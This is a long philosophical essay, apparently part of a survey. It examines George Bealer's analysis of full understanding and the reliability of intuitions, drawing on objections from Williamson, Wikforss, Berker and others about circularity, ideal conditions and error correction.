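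Ordinary performance errors tend to disappear when the speaker rests or looks again, but Peter's refusal would survive any amount of rest, and he can defend it. Williamson says that Peter no longer has any disposition to accept the sentence. Wikforss agrees that it would be ad hoc to attribute a hidden one to him, since nothing he does is evidence for it. A psychologist might find such evidence if, for instance, Peter hesitated before rejecting the sentence. But the claim is that everyone who understands the sentence must have the disposition, so one possible Peter who lacks it is enough to refute the claim.

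### Weaker links

Perhaps understanding a sentence like "Every vixen is a vixen" requires only that it seem true to you, which is easier to defend than requiring a disposition to believe it. The sentence may still seem true to Peter, as the naive truth schema does to logicians who reject it. This would explain why his view strikes other people as strange and why he needs a theory to support it. But seemings can fade too. After twenty years of teaching his own logic, Peter might find that the sentence no longer seems true, and it would be odd to say that he stopped understanding it when that happened.

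Rattan and Wikforss propose that understanding gives people a reason to accept certain sentences without compelling them to. Some sentences are so central to the use of a word that a speaker may accept them without evidence, and should do so unless she has a good enough reason not to. Peter and Stephen believe their theories are such reasons. But Rattan and Wikforss think that someone who rejected "Every vixen is a vixen" and could give no reason would obviously not understand it.

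Williamson's examples do not refute this proposal, because Peter's theory can defeat a reason that he nevertheless had. Audi's view also survives, because it requires justification and not assent. But it is still unclear where the reason comes from. Williamson holds that understanding contributes no more to knowing that vixens are female foxes than to knowing that there is a vixen in the garden. In both cases people need to understand the sentence before they can investigate whether it is true. Rattan and Wikforss reply that perception supports the belief about the garden, and ask what supports the belief that vixens are female foxes if understanding does not. This is a fair question, but a belief is not likely to be true just because it is central to how people use a word. People once treated being a fish as central to the idea of a whale.

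In her own paper, Wikforss defends a view that links understanding to a person's beliefs as a whole. She takes an example from Burge about someone who says she drinks orangutans for breakfast. The speaker might work at a zoo and have unusual habits, or a quack might have sold her an expensive cure he calls orangutan juice. If her other remarks fit one of these stories, she may well mean orangutans. If no such story emerges, we should conclude that she means orange juice. No single belief about orangutans is necessary, but the speaker's beliefs must be reasonable as a set when her word is interpreted in the ordinary way.

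Wikforss points out that Williamson tells an elaborate story about each of his dissenters, and she thinks we would not accept them as competent without it. Williamson says the stories only make the dissenters easier to understand in practice. He thinks we can also imagine native speakers with no theories who accept and reject the same sentences as Peter. Wikforss is not inclined to call such a speaker competent. She seems right about someone who rejects "Every vixen is a vixen" for no reason and behaves just as oddly with "every dog" and "every chair". It is less clear that she is right about someone who is odd only about this one sentence.

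Rattan and Wikforss add that Williamson's own theory of meaning commits him to a link of this kind. Williamson holds that people's thoughts have whatever contents would give them the most knowledge. In his example, Emanuel wrongly believes that he can read people's characters in their faces. He sees a stranger, Celia, and forms detailed beliefs that are false of her but happen to be true of Elsie, whom he has never met. If his thoughts had whatever contents made most of his beliefs true, they would be about Elsie, which is absurd. Williamson's principle avoids this result because Emanuel knows nothing about Elsie. Rattan and Wikforss argue that since very confused beliefs are not knowledge, the principle ties what people mean to their being reasonably rational.

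They also conclude that two people who mean the same thing by "vixen" must agree about a good deal. This needs a further step, because the principle requires each of them to know things, but not the same things. One might know about the foxes in her garden and the other about the anatomy of foxes. In any case, a link to someone's beliefs as a whole does little to help Boghossian's old project, since it doesn't explain how understanding a particular sentence justifies believing it.

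Warren is more optimistic about links to particular sentences. In *Defending understanding-assent links* (2021), he argues that Williamson has not shown that there are none. He doubts that anyone could speak our language without assenting to something. If nobody could, he suggests, perhaps every speaker must assent to one enormous sentence that joins all the sentences of the language with "or". Warren notes that this assumes people can form infinitely long sentences, and he does not rest his case on it. Even if people can form them, a speaker who accepts "snow is white" might not accept the enormous sentence, and Peter might also have a theory about "or" that keeps him from assenting.

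Warren also rejects the charge that understanding-assent links are dogmatic. One answer to the charge is that people can still give up a sentence, but in doing so they begin to use some word in a new sense, and they may have excellent reasons for that. Inquiry is then not threatened, since people can replace their concepts as well as their beliefs. But this answer again implies that innovators and their opponents never really disagreed, which is hard to believe in McGee's case.

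### What would refute Bealer?

Even if all of Williamson's examples succeed, they refute only the claim that understanding a sentence requires assenting to it now. Bealer requires only a capacity for intuitions. A person can have this capacity before she has the intuitions, and she can have an intuition without believing it.

Peter's sentence is also the wrong kind of test. Bealer would ask Peter whether the property of being a vixen is the property of being a female fox. Peter can say yes while rejecting "Every vixen is a female fox", because he can think that two descriptions pick out the same property even if nothing has it. His belief that there are no vixens doesn't count either, since theoretical processing begins with intuitions and not with what someone has read on the internet. The remaining issue is his view of "every", which concerns whether "Every F is a G" means only that nothing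 is an F without being a G, or also that there is at least one F.

If the first answer is correct, and a more intelligent Peter could reach it and keep it without changing how he understands "every", then Bealer can say that Peter fully understands the word today. If Peter could settle permanently on the second answer, Bealer has to say that Peter does not fully understand it. Williamson describes Peter only as he is now, so we can't tell which would happen. Stephen's case is even harder to predict, because logicians still disagree about vagueness.

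A counterexample to Bealer would have to be someone who fully understands a test proposition but fails in one of two ways. She might be able to reach a false answer that no improvement in her thinking would overturn. One possible thinker like this would show that full understanding does not guarantee correctness. Or she might have no way of reaching even the qualified answer that Bealer requires. This second case would be much harder to describe fully, because the description would have to rule out every way in which she, or anyone in the same epistemic situation, might think better or acquire new concepts.

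The first kind of counterexample might come from two logicians who disagree about "if". Suppose that both fully understand the word throughout, become as intelligent and attentive as anyone could be, learn all the relevant concepts and still settle permanently on incompatible answers to the same test question. At least one of them is wrong, and we can conclude that Bealer's analysis is false without knowing which. To defend it, Bealer would have to deny that both fully understood the word or that both were thinking well enough, and a critic will complain that he could say this about any dissenter.

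On Williamson's account of competence, both logicians fully understand "if" because both take a full part in the practice of using the word, whatever they would conclude in the end. If Williamson is right, Bealer's definition of full understanding is wrong, though it may still describe something worth having. But Williamson's standard makes it hard to explain why Burge's patient, a fluent speaker, did not fully understand "arthritis" before he spoke to his doctor. Anyone who thinks the doctor taught him what arthritis is, and not just where it can occur, will want a stricter standard than participation, though it need not be as strict as Bealer's.

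## Is the definition circular?

Critics who call Bealer's theory circular may mean any of three things. The first is that his wording seems to define full understanding in terms of understanding. The second is that a thinker who wonders whether she fully understands a concept seems to have nothing to consult except the intuitions in question. The third is that Bealer can blame any wrong intuition on poor understanding or poor thinking, so nothing could ever count against his theory. He has a good answer to the first complaint, but the other two are harder to meet.

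### Understanding in terms of understanding

Bealer defines determinateness as the mode of understanding such that anyone who understands a proposition in that mode meets certain conditions. This looks circular because the definition of a kind of understanding uses the word "understands."

A simpler analysis would be circular, as Bealer (2004) explains in *The Origins of Modal Error*. Suppose we said that a woman fully understands the concept of a multigon if and only if, when she is thinking well, her intuitions about multigons are true. She might fully understand that concept but be confused about rectangles, and so give the wrong answer when asked whether a rectangle can be a multigon. The analysis would then wrongly imply that she doesn't fully understand the concept of a multigon. We could prevent this by requiring her to fully understand every other concept in the question, but full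 understanding is what we were trying to define. In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, Bealer recalls that in 1987 he already explained intuition's tie to the truth by concept possession, but did not yet see how to give a general analysis that wasn't circular.

His solution borrows a device from the philosophy of mind. A functionalist defines pain by its causes and effects. Roughly, pain is a state that injury produces and that makes a person wince, worry and want it to stop. But worrying and wanting are mental states too, and their definitions may mention pain. Functionalists avoid the circle by replacing the names of mental states with variables, a technique from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. They say there are states *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ such that injury produces *s*₁, *s*₁ produces *s*₂ and *s*₃, and so on, and that pain is whatever has the role of *s*₁. The definition doesn't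 use the word "pain", though pain is one of the states that the variables range over.

Bealer replaces only one word in this way. He keeps "understand", "believe" and "intuition", and puts the variable *m* where a circular definition would have "determinately". He then considers every natural mode of understanding, including determinateness itself, and looks for the one that has the three properties of correctness, categorial completeness and noncategorial completeness. In his summary of a priori stability in the handout *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)*, Berker has the thinker "determinately" understanding the proposition throughout, where Bealer has her understanding it in mode *m*. Berker's wording would make a definition of determinate understanding circular.

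A definition can pick something out from a group that includes it. We can define the tallest person in a room as the one who is at least as tall as everyone there, even though "everyone there" includes that person. This works because the people are in the room whether or not anyone defines them. The modes of understanding must likewise exist independently of Bealer's definition, and he assumes that they do. He relies on this assumption when he leaves open how much confusion about neighbouring concepts is too much, because given realism there is a fact of the matter, and the variable covers it. Elsewhere he lets readers who are not realists interpret his terms in their own way, but someone who thought that modes of understanding were only our way of classifying thinkers could not rely on such facts to complete the definition.

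The definition could still be circular because of the new concepts a thinker acquires. A priori stability requires her answer to stay the same whatever concepts she adds. Suppose the woman with the multigons acquires the concept of a boundary, misunderstands it, and concludes that triangles are not closed figures. Her answer about multigons might then become wrong, so it would not have been stable. If Bealer required her to understand her new concepts fully, he would be using the notion he wants to define. He could instead require her to understand them in mode *m*, or say that such a serious confusion would stop her from understanding the question itself in mode *m*, as he says about confusion over background concepts in general. Neither reply mentions full understanding, so the complaint about wording fails. Someone who lacked the notion of understanding could not learn it from the definition,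 but Bealer aims to clarify the notion, not to reduce it to others.

### Testing four modes

The definition should pick out full understanding and exclude the weaker modes Bealer listed when he introduced the notion. The table compares four modes. A mode has a property only if everyone who understands anything in that mode meets the condition, so a single exception makes the entry "no".

| Mode of understanding | Correctness | Categorial completeness | Noncategorial completeness |
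|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistaken | No | No | No |
| With gaps | Unclear | No | No |
| By attribution only | Yes, trivially | No | Depends on the interpreters |

If a woman's misunderstanding leads her to settle permanently on a false answer about multigons, she fails on correctness. She also fails on categorial completeness, because she can't settle on the true answer as well. Burge's patient fails on noncategorial completeness, since he could not keep his misunderstanding after learning that arthritis occurs only in joints.

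A permanent gap about whether triangles are multigons is a failure of categorial completeness, and Putnam's ignorance of elms is a failure of noncategorial completeness. A gap may also lead to a false answer, because Bealer's procedure allows a thinker to build theories that go beyond her intuitions. If all her intuitions concern figures with five or more sides, the simplest theory that fits them may be wrong about triangles.

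A dog may possess the concept of an owner only by attribution. We may be right to say that it believes its owner is at the door, although nothing in the dog corresponds to our concept. The dog has no intuitions about what an owner is, and describing it as having them wouldn't supply any, because Bealer takes an intuition to be a conscious episode. If a cleverer dog began to have such intuitions, it would no longer possess the concept only by attribution. Because nobody who possesses a concept this way settles on any answer, true or false, this mode of possession is correct but not categorially complete. Whether the dog could go on believing truths about owners depends on how many such beliefs we would be willing to attribute to it.

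Correctness alone would therefore admit a mode that involves hardly any understanding. Completeness requires more, and for semantically stable identities it nearly guarantees correctness. Suppose that such an identity, *p*, is false. Its denial is then a true test proposition, so by completeness the thinker could settle on the denial, and her theory would affirm the denial everywhere northeast of some point on Bealer's chart. If she could also settle on *p*, her theory would affirm *p* everywhere northeast of some other point. A thinker who reached a position northeast of both points would then have to accept both *p* and its denial. So if an ideal theory is consistent and some possible thinker could reach such a position, nobody could settle on *p*. Bealer still needs correctness as a separate condition for propositions that aren't identities, because categorial completeness doesn't cover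 them.

The three properties in the table belong to modes of understanding, not to one person's grasp of one concept. The rote learner, whose true beliefs about water never affect his intuitions, therefore shows only that one man with a poor understanding of water can keep absorbing truths about it. Bealer needs a natural mode that everyone could keep while absorbing truths. "Understanding by rote" may be one, since many students seem to understand things that way.

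### How much work does "natural" do?

The definition would fail if every describable way of relating to a proposition counted as a mode. For example, we could say that a person *luckily* understands a proposition if he has some attitude toward it and is always right about it, both now and however much his thinking improves. This mode has all three properties by stipulation. Burge's patient correctly believes that arthritis is a disease, and we may suppose that no improvement in his thinking would change his mind, so he luckily understands that proposition. On Bealer's definition, a person determinately possesses a concept if he determinately understands at least one proposition that contains it. If lucky understanding counted as determinate understanding, the patient would determinately possess the concept of arthritis while believing that he had arthritis in his thigh.

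Bealer excludes such modes by considering only natural ones, just as he considered only natural attitudes when he defined a basic source of evidence. He contrasts "natural" with "Cambridge", the philosophers' term for features that involve no real difference in the thing that has them. A man becomes an uncle when his sister has a baby on another continent, even if nothing happens to him. Bealer starts from the thesis that the ways in which we ordinarily possess concepts are natural, and describes his project as finding the prominent natural modes.

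The definition would be circular again if our only reason for rejecting lucky understanding were that it is not real understanding. But we can also reject it because it is an attitude with a condition about truth attached, much as being an uncle depends on whether someone else has a child. Two people could consider two questions in exactly the same way, yet only one would luckily understand his question, simply because one answer was true and the other false. We can see this without knowing what full understanding is. Bealer similarly leaves "contrived identity" undefined because the notion does not presuppose determinate understanding.

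Some modes are harder to classify. Suppose a man cannot add, but his god makes the right answer to every addition question seem true to him. If the god is infallible by nature, this mode of understanding is correct and complete, and people who believe in divine illumination may think it natural. If it is natural, Bealer has to say that the man fully understands addition, because determinateness is the genus of all natural modes with the three properties. If it isn't, Bealer needs a reason other than that the man doesn't really understand. He did not accept telepathic guesses as evidence for the creature that made them, so he may not want to count intuitions supplied by a god as understanding.

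Some cases that the three properties leave open therefore depend on what counts as "natural," and Bealer is better off when he can avoid relying on that term. In his reply about Mary, for example, he could have dismissed her limited way of understanding as contrived, but he argued instead that it lacked categorial completeness.

The definition could avoid circularity and still explain nothing. A glass breaks easily because of how its molecules are bound together, and philosophers call this structure the categorical base of its fragility. Bealer suggests that determinateness, or full understanding, is the categorical base of the possibility of good intuitions. On this view, full understanding can explain why intuitions are reliable, although he describes the base only by what it makes possible. But he also allows readers who think no base is necessary to regard determinateness as the possibility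 itself. In that case, saying that a woman could have reliable intuitions about addition because she fully understands it would be like saying that a glass breaks easily because it is fragile. Bealer should insist on the base if he wants to answer Benacerraf's question.

### Knowing that one understands

Suppose a woman has the intuition that it is permissible to lie to a friend to spare his feelings, and she wonders whether to trust it. Berker worries that Bealer can tell her little more than that our intuitions about moral permissibility are evidence if and only if they are reliable, and that they are reliable if and only if we fully understand moral permissibility. She would then have to find out whether she fully understands it. According to the analysis, that depends on whether the answers she could settle on are true. Her only obvious way to check those answers is to consult more intuitions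 about permissibility.

Bealer's view differs slightly from this chain. He applies his test for basic evidence to intuition as a whole, not to intuitions about one subject, and he accepts that misunderstanding makes some intuitions unreliable. On his account, the woman's intuition gives her a reason to believe that the lie is permissible even if she misunderstands permissibility, so she doesn't have to prove first that she understands it. But she wanted to know whether this intuition was likely to be true, and learning that intuition is a good source in general doesn't help her much if people often misunderstand permissibility.

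Berker also applies the point to Bealer himself. Bealer's case for his theory consists largely of intuitions about evidence and concept possession, for instance that the telepathic guesser has no evidence and that a woman who understands "multigon" will be right about triangles. If Bealer has those two concepts only as Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis, his intuitions about them may be as unreliable as the patient's belief that he has arthritis in his thigh. Bealer can't reply that someone will fully understand the concepts one day, because he is using his intuitions about them now.

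Bealer's analysis is itself a test property-identity, since it identifies determinateness with the mode that has the three properties. If it is true and semantically stable, someone who fully understood it could settle that it is true. Bealer does not claim to have done this, and says he wants to commit himself only to the thesis that some analysis along these lines can work. Even if the theory implies that ideal thinkers would accept it, this gives it little support, because a false theory could imply the same.

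Bealer answers this kind of doubt by comparing intuition with perception. The philosopher William Alston complained that every argument for the reliability of observation relies on observation. Bealer thinks we can avoid that circle. The best explanation of how things look to us and what seems true to us implies that our senses are fairly reliable, so we can defend observation using phenomenal experience and intuition. We can defend phenomenal experience using intuition. Only intuition has nothing else to support it, so Bealer accepts a circle there. He adds that no one distrusts phenomenal experience just because its tie to the truth is unexplained.

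This is a good reply to someone who distrusts intuition only because it lacks an explanation. The woman with the intuition about lying has a more specific doubt, since she knows that people misunderstand concepts without noticing. Her intuition is also harder to check than a perception. If a stick looks bent in water, she can feel that it is straight, or take it out and measure it, but she has no second sense for checking whether a lie is permissible.

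Bealer answers that intuitions can correct one another. *The Origins of Modal Error* compares a temporary lapse in understanding to a cold, which a generally healthy patient gets over without treatment. Similarly, a thinker whose intuitions are good on the whole can find the mistaken ones by further reflection. He thinks intuitions about particular cases are the best guide, just as scientists who disagree about a measurement check where the needle points. Great philosophers from Parmenides to A. J. Ayer found general principles compelling that others found absurd, but people tend to agree about simple cases. *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy* calls this agreement "one of the most impressive general facts about human cognition".

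The comparison with a cold works for people whose understanding is basically sound, and the woman is asking whether hers is. Agreement with others gives her some reason to think it is, because it makes it less likely that she alone is confused. But a whole community can share an incomplete understanding, as Newton's contemporaries apparently did with limits.

Bealer also has a practical argument for carrying on even if an evil demon might be corrupting our simplest intuitions. If we give up, we will not find the truth, whereas if we carry on, we will find some of it if there is no demon and be no worse off if there is one. This may be sound advice for a mathematician, but in ethics, relying on a false intuition may leave both the person who relies on it and other people worse off than holding back would. In any case, the argument gives us a reason to rely on intuitions, not a reason to think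 that they are true.

Intuitions may still be evidence. Any defence of the most basic source of evidence has to use that source, so the circle is not a special fault of Bealer's theory. But the woman cannot use his theory to confirm that she understands permissibility. If her friend has the opposite intuition about lying, they cannot use it to work out which of them understands the concept better.

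The same difficulty affects one of Bealer's main premises, that it is possible for someone to fully understand concepts such as knowledge and goodness. Bealer says it would be ad hoc to deny this. The premise is easy to accept in the ordinary sense of "understand", but on his analysis it implies that some possible thinker could settle what knowledge is, provided that the concept is semantically stable. A reader who doubts that anyone could do this has a reason to doubt the analysis, even if they accept the premise in its ordinary sense.

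### Who is to blame for a wrong intuition?

If the woman in the multigon example had the wrong intuition, Bealer would conclude that she "does not really possess a determinate concept" or that her cognitive conditions "are not really fully normal". In 2004, he added another possibility, "some other such (perhaps presently unforeseeable) defeater". With this addition, he comes close to saying that her intuition will be right unless something makes it wrong.

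Bealer treats missing intuitions in a similar way. Kim and Orlando had suggested that a thinker might fully understand a question and still have no intuition that helps to answer it. Bealer replies that people have more intuitions as their intelligence increases. If someone had none about the question however intelligent she became, he says, we should conclude that she did not possess the concepts, because nothing else could explain the lack. But perhaps the concepts are clear and thought alone can't settle the question, which is how someone might regard the continuum hypothesis. Bealer suggests instead that people who think about sets may be "always dancing around a cloud of relevant concepts", without settling on any of them. He may be right, but the fact that a question is unanswered does not show that he is.

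Many good definitions determine in advance what counts as a failure. A valid argument can't have true premises and a false conclusion, so if the conclusion is false, either the argument is invalid or a premise is false. Nobody thinks this makes the definition of validity suspicious. If a child keeps getting sums wrong after rest, practice and explanation, we say that she doesn't understand addition yet, not that people can understand addition without being able to add. These cases are harmless because we can find out what went wrong. We can check a premise without first deciding whether the argument is valid, and we can check the child's sums with a calculator.

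With some concepts, Bealer can find independent evidence that a thinker's understanding or thinking is at fault. A psychologist can test a thinker's memory and attention without asking about arthritis, and a doctor can show Burge's patient a medical dictionary. With knowledge or goodness, a failure of understanding is much harder to separate from a disagreement about the answer. Suppose two intelligent, well-rested philosophers disagree about whether the driver among the poodles knows that there is a sheep in the pasture. Each can explain the case and follow the other's reasons. The only sign that one of them misunderstands knowledge may be an answer the other thinks is wrong. Bealer's theory allows each to say that the other's understanding or thinking must be at fault, but it gives neither a way to show it, so the complaint about immunity is right about cases like this one.

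Bealer also denies that experiments could refute him. He accepts that psychologists may find many mistaken intuitions, and even that a whole civilization might go wrong in its theories. But he thinks intuition's connection to the truth holds only in conditions that human beings at best approximate, so our failures would not disprove the connection. A superior species might be able to discover that our civilization had gone wrong, but he thinks we could not test this ourselves. He adds that existing experiments, such as those by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, did not check whether people had intuitions in his sense. For instance, the researchers did not ask whether an answer seemed necessarily true.

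Circularity would be a serious fault in a psychological theory. Bealer replies that his theory is conceptual, and he compares it with work in the 1930s on what a step-by-step method can calculate. Logicians replaced an informal idea of calculation with exact definitions, without needing experiments. But they had two advantages that Bealer lacks. Several of them devised very different definitions and proved that these covered exactly the same functions, which was strong evidence that they had captured the informal idea. Bealer offers no second, independent analysis of full understanding that agrees with his. The logicians also knew what would count as a counterexample, namely a method that a person could follow mechanically to calculate something that no Turing machine could. A counterexample to Bealer's analysis has to involve someone who fully understands a concept, and his defenders can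 always dispute whether she does.

Whenever Bealer blames a failure on poor understanding, he commits himself to a claim about who understands what, and some of these claims are hard to believe. If no possible thinker could permanently settle what knowledge is, Bealer would have to say that nobody has ever fully understood the concept of knowledge, and many people would sooner give up his analysis. He suggests that readers who disagree with him may be thinking of cases of incomplete possession. But he can't dismiss every contrary intuition about understanding in this way, because his own examples also depend on intuitions about understanding, and a critic could dismiss those just as easily.

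## What the ideal conditions assume, and whether they bear on actual thinkers

Bealer tests for full understanding by asking what a thinker could settle if she were thinking better, and he sets no upper limit on how much better. She may become as intelligent as any being could possibly be. If the laws of nature prevent this, a counterpart living under other laws can take her place.

### The tribe in a coma

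Bealer reaches this position through a series of stories about a tribe whose only language is the notation his logician used, in which some sentences have two possible readings. In the first story, the members fully understand these sentences, think as well as the logician and have the ideas they need to ask which reading is correct, and their intuitions are right. In the second, they lack those ideas, but their intuitions would be right if they acquired them. In the third, they fall asleep whenever anyone tries to teach them, but after drugs or surgery improve their minds, they too have the right intuitions.

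In the last story, the laws of nature ensure that any change that might enable them to consider the question sends them into an irreversible coma, and they die. The same would happen to any other creature in their world. Bealer holds that they still fully understand what they write because, under different laws, they or their counterparts could have the right intuitions. He gives the same reason in the case of the woman who could never experience grey.

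He is sure that such minds are possible because we can tell the two readings apart ourselves. But he regards this as an accident of the example, and says it would be a "preposterous form of anthropocentrism" to let facts about human beings limit the general definition. He is right that human limits shouldn't determine what counts as understanding. But we know that some mind can answer the tribe's question because we have answered it. If no human being could answer a question, we would have to assume that some possible mind could.

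Bealer says that for any finite level of intelligence, it seems possible for some being to be that intelligent, and he thinks that most central questions of philosophy require only finite intelligence. He takes no stand on whether infinite minds are possible. It is hard to stay neutral about this in mathematics, especially in the 2004 version of the theory, which applies completeness to every proposition that is necessarily true or necessarily false, not just to identities. Suppose that some claim about all whole numbers is true, but no finite proof establishes it and only a mind that checked every number could settle it. If infinite minds are impossible, the theory implies that nobody fully understands the claim. It would be odd if a schoolteacher's understanding of whole numbers depended on whether infinite minds are possible. Bealer lets readers who find the 2004 version too demanding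 return to identities alone, which would remove many such cases.

### What makes conditions better?

Bealer lists the relevant conditions as intelligence, attentiveness, memory, constancy "and so forth". If "better conditions" just meant "conditions in which intuitions are true", it would be trivial that intuitions are true in better conditions, and understanding a concept would not explain why intuitions about it are true.

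We can describe most of the listed conditions without mentioning true intuitions. A psychologist can test memory with lists of words, attentiveness by making small changes to a picture, and constancy by asking the same question a week later. Intelligence is harder to describe this way because intelligence tests reward correct answers, but those answers can be about subjects other than multigons. If a woman is good at chess and engineering, we have reason to call her intelligent before asking her about multigons. Her intelligence affects her thinking about everything, while her understanding of "multigon" mainly affects her thinking about multigons.

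Bealer does not claim that intelligence and understanding are completely independent. Boghossian objected that explaining true intuitions by understanding is like explaining opium's effect by its "dormitive virtue", which is just its power to put people to sleep. Bealer replies that the connection between understanding and truth is necessary, and that we may explain a necessary truth by stating the essences of the things it concerns. He holds that understanding essentially produces correct intuitions when the thinker is intelligent enough, and he allows that intelligence may have a matching essence. Functionalists define belief and desire together in a similar way. But belief and desire also have to fit what people do. Someone who wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge, for example, will tend to open the fridge. Similarly, a thinker's performance in other subjects gives some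 independent evidence of their intelligence.

Someone might improve in all four respects and still be wrong. Bealer imagined a species whose intuitions about possibility are systematically shifted. Better memory and attention wouldn't correct the shift, and constancy would preserve it. Even a very intelligent member of the species might find no inconsistency. Bealer would have to say that these creatures don't fully understand possibility. He can say this without making "better conditions" trivial, but the fewer conditions he lists, the more errors he has to attribute to poor understanding.

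Influences outside the list cause a worse problem. Suppose a brilliant, attentive woman with an excellent memory and steady opinions gives a wrong answer because of a prejudice. Her error isn't stable in Bealer's sense, because she could think just as well without the prejudice and reach the truth. The error therefore threatens completeness but not correctness. A true answer is stable only if she could not reach a different one at any higher cognitive level while understanding the question in the same way. If a prejudice could still mislead her at such a level, the true answer isn't stable either, and she can't settle the question however well she understands it. A demon who could corrupt the intuitions of thinkers at every level would make every true answer unstable.

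Bealer has several ways to exclude these cases. He could say that prejudice and demons worsen a thinker's cognitive conditions, but then "and so forth" would cover anything that leads intuition astray. He could say that someone under their influence no longer fully understands the question. Or he could say that she has not carried out the procedure properly, since it asks her to try to "expunge the potentially corrupting influence of doxa" (mere opinion), but she may try and fail. In his strictest statement, he drops the details of the procedure and assumes that a rational thinker with enough concepts "will eventually do the right thing". This is reasonable if her only fault is slowness, but not if a demon is deceiving her. We can therefore specify better conditions for ordinary faults, such as forgetfulness, without referring to their effect on intuition. But to guarantee stable answers,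 Bealer also has to exclude every other source of error, and he identifies these only by their effect on intuition.

### When understanding does not survive improvement

An answer is stable if the thinker would give it again whenever her thinking improved *while she still understood the question in the same mode*. If no better thinker could understand the question in that mode, any answer she gives is trivially stable, just as "every unicorn in the garden is white" is true in modern logic if the garden has no unicorns.

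This is not a problem when the understanding is bad. Suppose Burge's patient could keep his misunderstanding only as long as he was no cleverer than he is now, because a sharper mind would notice that it did not fit the other things he knew. His false answer about the thigh would then count as stable because no better thinker could share the misunderstanding. That means only that his way of understanding arthritis lacks correctness, which is the right result. Someone with a gap in her understanding might settle on a true answer that counts as stable for the same reason. But her way of understanding would pass Bealer's test only if the same happened with every true identity that anyone could understand in that way.

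Trivial stability would be more serious if it affected full understanding. If no mind above a certain level could fully understand some concept, perhaps because such minds would always replace it with finer ones, a false answer from a thinker just below that level could count as stable. Full understanding would then lack correctness. Bealer's 1999 definition reduces this danger because it also covers second attempts at the same level, so one careless mistake would not be enough. To remove the danger completely, he has to assume that a thinker can improve without losing full understanding.

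He simply supposes this in the stories about the tribe. It is plausible for addition, since mathematicians don't stop understanding addition when they learn more mathematics. People can also understand a concept they no longer use, as historians of chemistry understand *phlogiston*, so a mind that drew much finer distinctions might still understand rough everyday concepts such as *heap* even if it had no use for them.

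### Drawing a blank

Bealer replied to Kim, Sosa and Orlando that the scope of intuition grows with intelligence, so a thinker who had no intuition about a question at any possible level of intelligence could not fully understand it. Bealer also asked how this thinker's case would differ from the logician's.

One difference is that the logician is asking what he means by a sentence he uses, and the story stipulates that he means something definite. It would be strange if no amount of thought could reveal it. Other test identities connect properties that a thinker may understand separately, such as being recursive and being Turing computable. Nobody thinks that logicians misunderstood these two notions until someone proved them equivalent. If no proof were possible for another such pair, the reason might lie in the properties and not in anyone's grasp of them. Bealer could deny that there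 is such a pair, so this isn't a counterexample, but it does answer his question about what else could explain the blank.

Bealer also allows exceptions to the claim about scope in his later work. In a note to the 2004 paper, he says that philosophers who learn to set aside their empirical beliefs will have fewer intuitions about natural kinds. For instance, they will no longer have the intuition that water must contain hydrogen if they only suppose that all the water on Earth is H₂O, without relying on it. He can accept such losses because, for concepts like water, his analysis requires only intuitions about counterparts. He argued in 1996 that, for the central concepts of philosophy, neither limited intelligence nor the need for observation would stop the scope of intuition from growing.

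### Elementary questions

Actual people never reach ideal conditions, so Bealer has to explain why those conditions matter to them. He claims that we already approximate ideal conditions for "suitably elementary" propositions, and that the more elementary the propositions are, the more reliable our theories about them will be. He suggests that a stable answer might be easy to reach for a proposition as simple as "red is red". A child and a genius agree that two is less than three, and it is hard to believe that a still greater genius would disagree.

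On harder questions, thinking better does not always bring a person closer to the truth, because an answer may change several times before it settles. In chess, a beginner may sacrifice her queen by accident, an average player may see why the move looks bad, and a grandmaster may see that it wins. The average player thinks better than the beginner but is wrong about a move the beginner got right. An "elementary" question must therefore be one on which our answer has stopped changing, and we can't always tell that from how simple the question looks. The naive truth schema looks simple, and Bealer rejects it. He trusts intuitions about particular cases more than general principles, but many people are at first wrong about the impossible barber, which is a particular case.

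Bealer says that his analysis of understanding implies the tie to truth that a basic source of evidence needs, but Berker doubted this in *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 2)*. An artificial example shows how a thinker's answers could all become stable without most of them being correct at any level. Suppose a thinker at level *n* has intuitions about 10ⁿ questions. She gets the new questions at each level wrong, then gets them right at every higher level. At level 3, she is right about the 100 questions from level 2 and wrong about the 900 new ones. At level 4, she is right about those 1,000 and wrong about 9,000 new ones. Every question eventually gets a true and stable answer, as full understanding requires, but at every level she is wrong about nine questions in ten, so intuition would not be a basic source of evidence for her. Bealer could reasonably reply that real improvement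 isn't like this.

Stability at some higher level also does little to show that we can trust an intuition today. Berker says that Bealer vindicates our present intuitions only if we now fully possess the relevant concepts. Even full possession is not enough, because it guarantees only that stable answers are true, and today's answer may not be stable yet.

### How thinkers find their mistakes

Bealer (2004) therefore needs an account of how people who are not ideal can discover that an intuition is wrong. He focuses on intuitions about what is possible or necessary, and begins with familiar kinds of error. Some people are wrong about the barber because they have not thought hard enough. Galileo's puzzle about infinity depends on a missed distinction. It seems that there can't be as many odd numbers as whole numbers, although we can pair them one to one. Other mistakes come from misunderstanding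 a concept, as with Burge's patient, or from describing an example incompletely.

The word "could" is another apparent source of error. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. Intuitively, Hesperus and Phosphorus could have turned out to be different things, but Venus could not have been a different thing from itself. Bealer concludes that both intuitions are correct, because the first means only that people with the same evidence as early astronomers might have been looking at two different objects. To separate the two senses of "could", he recommends asking whether a proposition is *contingent*, because that word has no sense that concerns evidence. Someone who accepts that Hesperus is Phosphorus and shares Kripke's intuitions will not call the identity contingent.

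The last source is what Bealer calls local misunderstanding, a temporary lapse that he compares to a cold. In one example from his own teaching, it seemed to a student that −3 was a prime number, so he concluded that the definition of "prime" covered negative numbers. But it also seemed to him that a prime is divisible only by itself and one, and −3 equals 3 × −1. He saw too that 3 equals −1 × −3, so 3 would not be prime either if negative factors counted. He concluded that the definition covers only natural numbers. Bealer says this shows that the student had understood the concept all along.

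The student reasoned well, but he could have resolved the conflict differently. In modern algebra −3 counts as a prime, because algebraists ignore factors of 1 and −1. He could have kept his first intuition and revised the one about divisibility. We cannot tell from his reasoning alone whether he corrected a lapse or chose between two good concepts.

Bealer's other example is an imagined disagreement between Putnam and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. It seems to Putnam that the liquid on Twin Earth isn't water, and it seems to Carnap that it is. Bealer finds it incredible that either of them simply misunderstands an everyday concept, so he supposes that Carnap's theories have temporarily disrupted his understanding. Carnap could correct this by considering other cases, such as a planet whose apparent diamonds are cubic zirconia, a material used for fakes. Bealer says that Carnap would come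 to agree with Putnam "in the fullness of time".

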